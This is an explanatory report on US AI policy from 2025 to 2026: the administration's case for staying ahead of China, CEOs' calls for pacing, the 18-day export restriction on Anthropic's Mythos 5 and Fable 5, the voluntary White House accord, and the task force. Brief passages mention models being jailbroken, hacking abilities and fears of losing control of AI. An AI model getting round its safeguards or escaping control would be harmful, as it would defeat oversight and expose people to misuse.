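# The second Trump administration, the pace of AI, and the claim that leading in AI gives decisive power

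## Terms, people and events

Since January 2025 the United States government has treated leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a national goal. Three days into his second term, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials see China as the main rival. In September 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most advanced AI asked for a slower pace, and Trump refused.

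Much of the dispute stems from an older claim that the first country to build very advanced AI would gain power its rivals could not counter. People debate that claim using a few technical terms, and they also use the everyday phrase "leading in AI" to mean several different things.

### The vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, its weights, which an automatic process adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Today's frontier model may be unremarkable in a year or two. The best models that exist are not always on sale. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes more powerful models that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI use internally and have not released.

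Compute is the computing power that companies need to train models and run them for users. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the thousand. Governments can restrict who gets those chips through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or sending goods, software or know-how abroad. In AI these controls mostly concern advanced chips, since a country that cannot buy them has to make its own or do with less compute, but they can also apply to models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that the White House used export control law in June 2026 to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks. The White House had no safety law specific to AI to use instead.

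Abilities can spread from the leader to everyone else through open-weight models and distillation. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot take it back. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent distillation, because paying customers still see the outputs.

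Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. The process can be partial, as when an AI writes most of the code for its successor but people still decide what is worth trying. If the process speeds up research enough, a country that is slightly ahead might pull further ahead without any extra effort.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the word in the titles of two essays in autumn 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* and its sequel. A pause is a stronger measure, in which developers stop for a time.

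Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, and on 29 September 2026 he ordered the federal government to adopt his term in official usage, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An American official who mentions super intelligence after that date may mean any kind of AI, including a chatbot.

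### Four ways of leading in AI

Garekar quotes Trump telling reporters in September 2026, "We're leading China in AI." Vice President JD Vance had said much the same in Paris in February 2025. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reproduces a passage in which Vance supported the claim by citing American strength in chip design, frontier algorithms and applications. These are separate strengths. A country can design the best chips and sell many of them abroad, or invent an application that foreigners use more than its own citizens do.

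When people talk about a lead in AI, they most often mean a lead in models, which they usually measure in months. If an American company releases a model in January, and a Chinese company first matches its test scores in July, the American lead is six months. This measure depends on which tests one picks, and it normally leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. A six-month lead also means a larger gap in ability when AI is improving faster.

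A lead in compute means having more computing power, measured in chips or in the electricity that data centres use. More compute helps a country lead in models because it allows larger training runs and more experiments. It also determines how many copies of a model the country can run at once, which may matter as much as having the best model.

Adoption, which scholars also call diffusion, is the spread of AI through an economy, a government and the armed forces. The leader in adoption is the country whose firms, offices and public services use the technology most widely, whoever built it. Military use covers AI in weapons, intelligence and planning. It is the hardest of the four to compare, partly because much of it is secret. Buying a good model does not by itself give an army a lead, since soldiers have to learn to use it and commanders have to trust it.

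Different countries can hold these leads at the same time, as they did in 2025. American companies had the best models, and the United States had the most compute. By Microsoft's estimates, though, more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and in Singapore used AI, against little more than a quarter in the United States. And Ukraine, which had built no frontier model, had a fair claim to first place in using AI in combat, because it was flying AI-guided drones in a full-scale war. (The American armed forces remained far stronger overall, which is a different thing.)

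A policy can therefore protect one lead and do little for another. Limits on chip sales affect a rival's compute directly and its models more slowly. They have less effect on how well its factories and army units use the AI they already have.

### The people

Trump is the central figure on the American side, and Basu says he increasingly treats AI dominance as part of his legacy. Vance set out the administration's approach to foreign governments early on in his Paris speech.

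Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has long been central to the administration's AI policymaking, according to Gold and Talcott's *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* (2026). On 20 September 2026 he led talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, where the American side proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other about AI safety. Five days later Trump ruled him out as "AI czar", the informal name for a White House official in charge of AI, saying he wanted him to stay at the Treasury. *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports both events.

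President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Bessent, sound slightly different on China. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at the start of October, as reported in The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A day later, Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but acknowledged that more cooperation between the two countries was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

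David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was the White House AI adviser, or czar, and shaped much of the administration's policy. He now co-chairs the President's science and technology council, and he attacked the idea both times the companies proposed a slowdown. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since taken over the coordination of federal work on AI. Trump chose him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

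Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the industry's most prominent advocate of pacing. Sam Altman is the chief executive and a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI and runs the rocket company SpaceX.

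These four are competitors, and they did not all commit equally. VandeHei and Allen write that Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, whereas Hassabis and Musk "backed the direction". They also do not always represent their companies in Washington. When Trump met the industry on 29 September, Greg Brockman attended for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Altman was giving a speech at an OpenAI event that day.

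Unlike them, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of advanced AI chips, has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called the fears "a hoax" in a live telephone call with Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Nvidia sells the chips that everyone else in the dispute needs, so Huang has a commercial interest in fast growth. Sacks would answer that Amodei has a commercial interest too, in rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

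### Chronology

- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179. Three days earlier he had revoked President Joe Biden's order on safe AI, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.
- 11 February 2025: Vance speaks at the AI Action Summit in Paris, for about fifteen minutes by the timing in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan*, which the January order had called for, according to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).
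- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity after a postponement in May, as reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
- June 2026: The White House bans Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 19 September 2026: Trump announces plans for an "AI force" and an AI czar, and promises not to hinder the industry's growth, according to The News International's *Trump’s ‘AI force’ and ‘AI Czar’ roles explained* (2026).
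- 20 September 2026: Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in New York. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, meet in Washington later that week.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord, a voluntary agreement under which the companies police themselves.
- 4 October 2026: Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, Altman and Hassabis renew their appeals for limits on AI, within hours of one another.

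### The positions and what divides them

The administration holds that the United States must keep its lead over China and must not slow down. Its critics dispute different parts of this position. Some scholars think being first matters less than adoption, since a country gains wealth and military strength from a technology by using it widely. Amodei and his allies want to keep America ahead but use part of the lead for safety by pacing development. Others want to end the race.

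The power that some say the leader in AI would gain is called a decisive strategic advantage. The term means a superiority, in technology and other areas, large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. The first factual question in the dispute is whether an AI lead would give one country that much power over another. If it would, coming second could be a disaster, and Chinese leaders have as much reason to fear that as American leaders do. If the leader would gain only the ordinary benefits of good technology, a government can weigh the harm from a delay of some months against other harms.

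How much the United States could slow down and stay ahead depends on the size of its leads in models and compute, and on how fast others can catch up through distillation, open-weight models or their own research. It would lose a six-month lead if it delayed for a year, unless its followers also slowed down.

The argument for speed assumes that China is also trying to build the most advanced AI first. A Chinese government that cared mostly about adoption would be a different kind of rival. If China does share that goal, the United States would need one of two things to slow down: a lead large enough that it could give some of it up, or an agreement with Beijing to slow as well, with a way to check that both sides were complying.

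## The administration's case for keeping the lead

Officials have made their argument for speed only in parts, spread across an executive order, a speech, an action plan, a national security strategy and a Pentagon memo, all from the twelve months after Trump returned to office. Trump gave the shortest version in September 2026, as the AI companies began to ask for a slower pace.

### What officials mean by dominance

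Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made "dominance" in AI the official goal in January 2025 but did not define the word. Trump gave three purposes for the policy: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He treated American leadership as something the country already had and could lose through bad policy. The order does not mention China or any other rival. The obstacles Trump had in mind were domestic, and he told agencies to look for anything they had done under Biden's AI order that stood in the way, and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

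Vance took the case abroad less than three weeks later. He told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: to make American AI the "gold standard" worldwide, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and ensure that workers benefit. He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American-designed and American-made chips, according to The Post Millennial's *JD Vance lays out plan for American AI dominance at Paris summit*.

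Some of Vance's reasons were political. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, watch their citizens and spread propaganda abroad, and he promised to block such efforts (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). On this view, it matters who builds the world's AI as well as how good it is, because AI may reflect its builder's politics.

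The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the fullest account of dominance. Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. They wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here includes chips, data centres, models and applications, and the firms and governments that build on them. Standards matter commercially because they determine which products work together, so a country that has adopted American standards will find it easier to buy American products and harder to buy a rival's.

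The three officials predicted that winning would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", with new materials and medicines, new forms of education, and advances in mathematics. They also cared about values, and the plan proposes to support open-weight models "founded on American values" and to test Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points.

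By November 2025 the administration had added peace to its reasons for keeping the lead. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) lists five core interests abroad. One is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". In the chapter on Asia, officials argued that economic and technological preeminence is the surest long-term way to prevent a large war, because a rival that expects to lose will not start one.

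That strategy also says that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and must stop other nations from dominating. If this disclaimer is sincere, AI dominance means something less than a decisive strategic advantage, because America would stay ahead to deter its rivals and would not try to rule them. But the Action Plan opens with a quotation in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A military planner in Beijing who read both would have little reason to rely on the disclaimer.

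Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave dominance a more practical meaning in a memo of 9 January 2026, which set out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He described the American lead as a lead in integrating AI into the armed forces, and most of his orders concern how the forces use it. He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables", and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Seven projects are to set the pace, including GenAI.mil, which is meant to give leading American models to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff, and Swarm Forge, which pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. When Hegseth launched the strategy in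 Texas, he said the aim was that no adversary could exploit the technology, according to *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

### Trump's remarks in September 2026

On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 13 September, the day after the essay, reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him about a slowdown. He replied that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

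In the same exchange he conceded, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but then complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. On the way home that day he told reporters that he would not play down concerns about AI and that America was "leading by a lot", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026).

By Monday Trump sounded less flexible. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. In his telephone call to Huang that day, he dismissed the fears as a hoax. Garekar quotes him adding, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

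On 29 September, the day he signed the White House accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people navigate government services. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised at the unveiling to "never stifle" the growth of AI, which he expects to outdo the industrial revolution. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". The two governments had agreed the week before to open a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear that he had not wanted to go much further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

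It is hard to judge how much Trump's concession on guardrails means, since he never named one he would accept. He has ruled out measures that hold back growth. The accord provides for an outside audit of a company's safety controls, which need not hold back growth, and it mentions possibly turning its steps into law over time. So Trump may accept some safety rules, as long as they do not slow the industry down.

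### The argument in five premises

Put together, the documents and the remarks make an argument with five premises:

1. AI will decide which countries are powerful.
2. The United States and China are in a single contest over it.
3. The United States is ahead.
4. Restraint would cost the United States its lead.
5. The risks of moving fast are small, or the government and the companies can manage them.

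The conclusion is that the United States should not slow down. Officials have supported some of these premises much better than others.

**AI decides national power.** The November strategy places AI among the fields that "will decide the future of military power", alongside quantum computing and autonomous systems. Hegseth expects AI to redefine military affairs within a decade. Both claims are weaker than "whoever wins AI wins", because a technology can change the balance of power, as oil and aircraft did, without giving decisive power to the country that had it first. Officials do not explain in any of the five texts how an AI lead would let one country command another, and the benefits they list, such as growth and influence over standards, are matters of degree.

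One passage in the White House plan, however, implies that officials expected rivals to catch up with today's American models fairly soon. The plan calls for the government to test American frontier models for dangerous abilities, partly because those models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have in the near future. If rivals do catch up that quickly, the country would have to keep renewing its lead.

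Trump asserts most clearly that there is a single contest with China. The documents are more mixed. Hegseth wrote of a race against "adversaries" without naming any. The November strategy's chapter on Asia is largely about trade and expresses hope for a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". That is hard to reconcile with a race that has one winner and one loser, because both sides can gain from trade.

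Officials also offer no evidence that China is trying to build the most advanced AI first. The Action Plan recommended collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and regularly comparing how far rival countries' armed forces and spy agencies had adopted AI. Those are sensible steps for a government unsure what its rival is doing, but until it finds out, it is assuming that both countries are racing toward the same goal.

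The premise that America leads in AI has the best support. The Action Plan claims first place for the United States in data centre construction, computing hardware performance and models, and outside estimates broadly support the claims about models and compute. But a summary on the government's website, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of parts of the plan in a database of AI policy, adds that other countries, including adversaries, had "raced ahead of us" in gathering scientific data, and that large American organisations were slow to adopt AI. "Leading by a lot" is therefore a fair description in some areas but doubtful in others.

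Officials often assert that restraint would lose the United States its lead in AI, but they have offered little evidence. They usually object to regulation, as Vance did in Paris when he argued that onerous rules would paralyse a promising technology and favour the companies that already dominate it. Their closest thing to evidence is in the November strategy, which says that continental Europe's share of the world economy fell from 25 percent in 1990 to 14 percent. Officials attributed the fall partly to regulation, but they meant regulation of every kind, and some of the fall reflects faster growth in Asia.

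Rules can also help adoption. The Action Plan lists complicated regulations among the reasons for slow adoption in fields such as health care, but it also lists "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital may hold off buying an AI system because nobody has established what counts as a safe one. A good standard could then speed up adoption, even if developers took some time to meet it.

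Vance has spoken more directly about pacing, which is a separate matter from red tape. In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*, asked him whether the government could pause AI if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. That worry applies to pausing alone, not to an agreement that also bound China. He did not say how long a pause, or how small a lead, he had in mind.

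**The risks are small or manageable.** Trump says the risks are small, but gives no reason beyond his confidence that the bad outcomes will not happen. His officials have usually been more careful, saying that the government can manage them. Their Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make AI systems easier to understand and control. It also called for the Commerce Department's AI centre to test frontier models with the companies that make them.

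Vance stayed close to this position in September 2026. On the day of Trump's call to Huang, he said the administration was concerned about the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it odd that companies were begging for regulation, and he suspected a "Trojan horse".

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably an AI system does what people intend. He offered no comparison of the two risks to support this. He could be right about a planning tool that a staff officer checks before anyone acts on it, but this is less obvious for software that helps to choose targets. His memo covers both. One of the seven projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps that run from finding a target to striking it.

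How much risk is worth accepting to develop AI quickly depends on what America would lose by slowing down, so the argument for speed relies heavily on the claim that AI determines national power. Officials have stated that claim far more often than they have explained it.

Trump treats a big lead as a reason to do nothing with China, but it could equally be a reason to slow down a little. "We're leading by a lot" and "we cannot afford to slow down" can both be true only if competitors are catching up quickly or if a small lead later would be decisive.

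### Finishing first and supplying the world

Officials use "winning" to mean two things. One is building the most powerful AI before anyone else does. The other is supplying other countries, so that their economies run on American chips and models.

Trump's talk of a race with no second place and the Action Plan's comparison with the space race are both about finishing first. The space race is an awkward precedent, though, because the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another two decades after the United States reached the Moon in 1969.

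In the plan's chapter on diplomacy, officials mainly proposed exporting American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Failing to meet these countries' demand, they wrote, would be an "unforced error", because the customers would turn to America's rivals. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described this as a marked change from the Biden administration, which had relied mainly on controlling exports of advanced chips. Biden's last rules, issued in January 2025, would have limited access to computing power around the world, and they angered allies. Trump withdrew them and announced large AI deals with the Gulf states. The White House strategy later counted those states' support for American AI among the achievements of his May 2025 visits.

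A supplier's success comes in degrees. A country with 60 percent of the world market is doing well, but a rival with 30 percent is still in business, and the competition between them has no end point.

The same policies often serve both aims, such as building more power stations and data centres and supporting a healthy chip industry. The aims conflict over who should get American chips. A government that wanted above all to finish first would keep scarce chips for its own laboratories, while one that wanted to supply the world would sell them widely. The Action Plan proposes selling chips to allies, denying them to adversaries, and exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them from reaching adversaries. Whether to sell to China is still disputed, because chips sold there might keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware but would also help them catch up.

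Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. The plan calls for leading American open models because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards. But Chinese laboratories can learn from those models too, so each release may both win users for American technology and shorten the American lead in models.

The two aims also differ in how much speed matters. In a race to finish first, a three-month delay could be decisive if the leaders were close together. The same delay would matter less to a supplier, because most customers do not need the most capable model and also care about price and reliability. Some foreign governments might prefer a supplier whose models had passed a demanding safety test. But if the United States slowed down for a long time and China did not, American companies could lose those customers to Chinese ones.

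## What the administration has done about the pace of AI

Since January 2025 the administration has removed federal rules on frontier AI, tried to stop the states from imposing their own, and refused the companies' request for a slower pace. It has also made a company withdraw two of its newest models for more than two weeks. Officials have been willing to step in when they thought a particular model was a security danger, but not to limit how fast AI in general improves.

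### Biden's order and the state laws

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the day he returned to office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists safety, privacy, discrimination and lost jobs among the order's concerns. For frontier models, its main provision required developers to tell the government what they were training, how they were protecting the weights and how the models had done in safety tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry. The requirement applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, more than any known model had used at the time.

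Biden's order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. By revoking it, Trump therefore deprived the government of information but probably did little to speed up development.

States could still pass their own AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to protect the industry from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on that list can lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

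A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress or a court can do that, so companies had to keep obeying the state laws in the meantime. The complaint about inconsistency would also support a single strict national rule. But Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" framework, so he evidently objected to how much the state laws required as well as to their number.

### Government review of new models

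The administration became more cautious in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. A model that can find software flaws can help people repair them or break in. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces Trump's next AI order to the Mythos announcement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the new caution with the administration's original belief that a hands-off policy would best ensure victory over China.

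Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives in the Oval Office on 21 May, but he called off the event because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him telling reporters that America was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

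Trump signed a narrower version of the order in private on 2 June. It gives the government 30 days to review a model before its release, down from 90 in the draft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, the government encourages but does not require developers to give it and some "trusted partners" early access to new models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Trump expressly ruled out any mandatory system of licences, permits or clearance before release.

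Most of the order's requirements fall on government agencies. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Latham & Watkins, list the main ones. Agencies must strengthen their own cybersecurity, set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and help state and local authorities get AI tools for defence. They had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for developers. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

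PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, likened the June order to the Biden rule that Trump had revoked. The two have a similar purpose, but Biden required companies to share the results of their own tests, whereas Trump invited them to let officials examine a model before its public release. Companies can decline and give the government nothing, but those that accept give it more than Biden required.

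Trump's worry about the lead explains why he wanted a shorter review, though a 90-day review might have set America back less than he feared. A developer can keep using a new model internally while officials examine it, and can use it to help build the next one, so a longer review would not directly have slowed research. But customers would have had to wait, which would have slowed adoption, cost the companies sales and given Chinese firms more time to offer something comparable.

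The administration finished the framework in early August and then declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. The framework applies to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available today. On 9 September, a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Their request is reasonable even if some of the tests have to stay secret, because without the text outsiders can't tell what officials look for in a model or what they do if they find it.

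### The restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licences for AI models, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two closely related models from Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use in early June, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had some of its cybersecurity safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted groups, mainly for defending computer systems, as described in Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

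On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disabled them for all its customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An online service often does not know its users' nationality, so blocking everyone is the surest way to block foreigners. The order even affected the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency, which had been using the latest Mythos.

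The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence for exports that might threaten national security. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used that term when he withdrew the requirement, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

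The stated concern was that malicious users could jailbreak the two models, according to Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards, often just by wording a request cleverly. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, officials let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands. The restriction had lasted 18 days.

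So the government can take a frontier model off the market within a day, although Congress has never authorized it to license AI. Its power to do so covers only foreigners' access, so a company that could prove all its users were American might have been able to keep serving them. The power doesn't clearly cover training, though the rule on deemed exports might let officials disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers.

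Officials also face few checks on how they use it. They do not have to publish a standard for what counts as too dangerous, and Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the court review that agencies normally face. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

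The Center for American Progress argues that the unpublished framework and the June controls amount to licensing in practice. That may be too strong, since a developer can still release a model without asking for approval. But a developer that has seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product has a good reason to volunteer for review, so the framework is less voluntary than it looks.

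The restriction seems to conflict with the administration's case for speed, because it set back an American company and no Chinese one. Officials could reply that they were keeping dangerous abilities away from foreign attackers, which is the purpose of export controls. They were also responding to a specific flaw, and Anthropic could get its models back by fixing it. In September, by contrast, the companies wanted more time to deal with dangers that nobody could yet describe as exactly, and Trump refused.

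### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September was Trump's alternative. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and seven people signed it: Trump, Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Each company promised to put in place "four layers of controls and audits", which appear in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

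1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

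The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve.

This resembles how large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave those accounting checks legal force through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The AI accord has no such legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that broke its promises would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and the President's displeasure.

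The auditors' job is also narrow. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore confirm that every control was working at a company whose controls were too weak. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The four steps don't limit what a model can do, how much compute a company uses to train it, or how soon the next one follows, so a developer could carry out all four and still go faster than before.

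The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Even if Congress codified them word for word, the law would only regulate how companies check themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, speaking the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

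Critics objected mainly to relying on the companies' good behaviour. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks. The reporters found that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to take them, so the accord may not change much.

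It also had defenders. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and noted that innovation includes work on safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

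A company can still choose to slow down alone. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and Altman said the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that do not, and the accord does nothing to prevent that.

### The task force since October

On the day of the signing, Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the members of the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Bessent are members. Fortune reported that Trump said the force would consult consumers,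 public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Trump had announced plans for an "AI force" before the accord, so the force may not be the committee he suggested at the signing, but it seems to have taken that committee's place.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for it to advise on how the government should handle AI. That period ends around mid-February 2027. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

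The last of these subjects could include the fear that people will lose control of AI, which is a large part of the companies' case for pacing, but the pace of development is not a separate subject. Sacks, who opposes a slowdown, co-chairs the council that will write the report. The task force began by ordering a study, which is different from checking whether the companies are keeping their promises.

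### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. It was considering a bill in autumn 2026, while Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which safety advocates considered weaker. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, because the members elected in November's midterms take their seats that day. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses, so for the next two years a federal law will probably need his consent, whichever party controls Congress.

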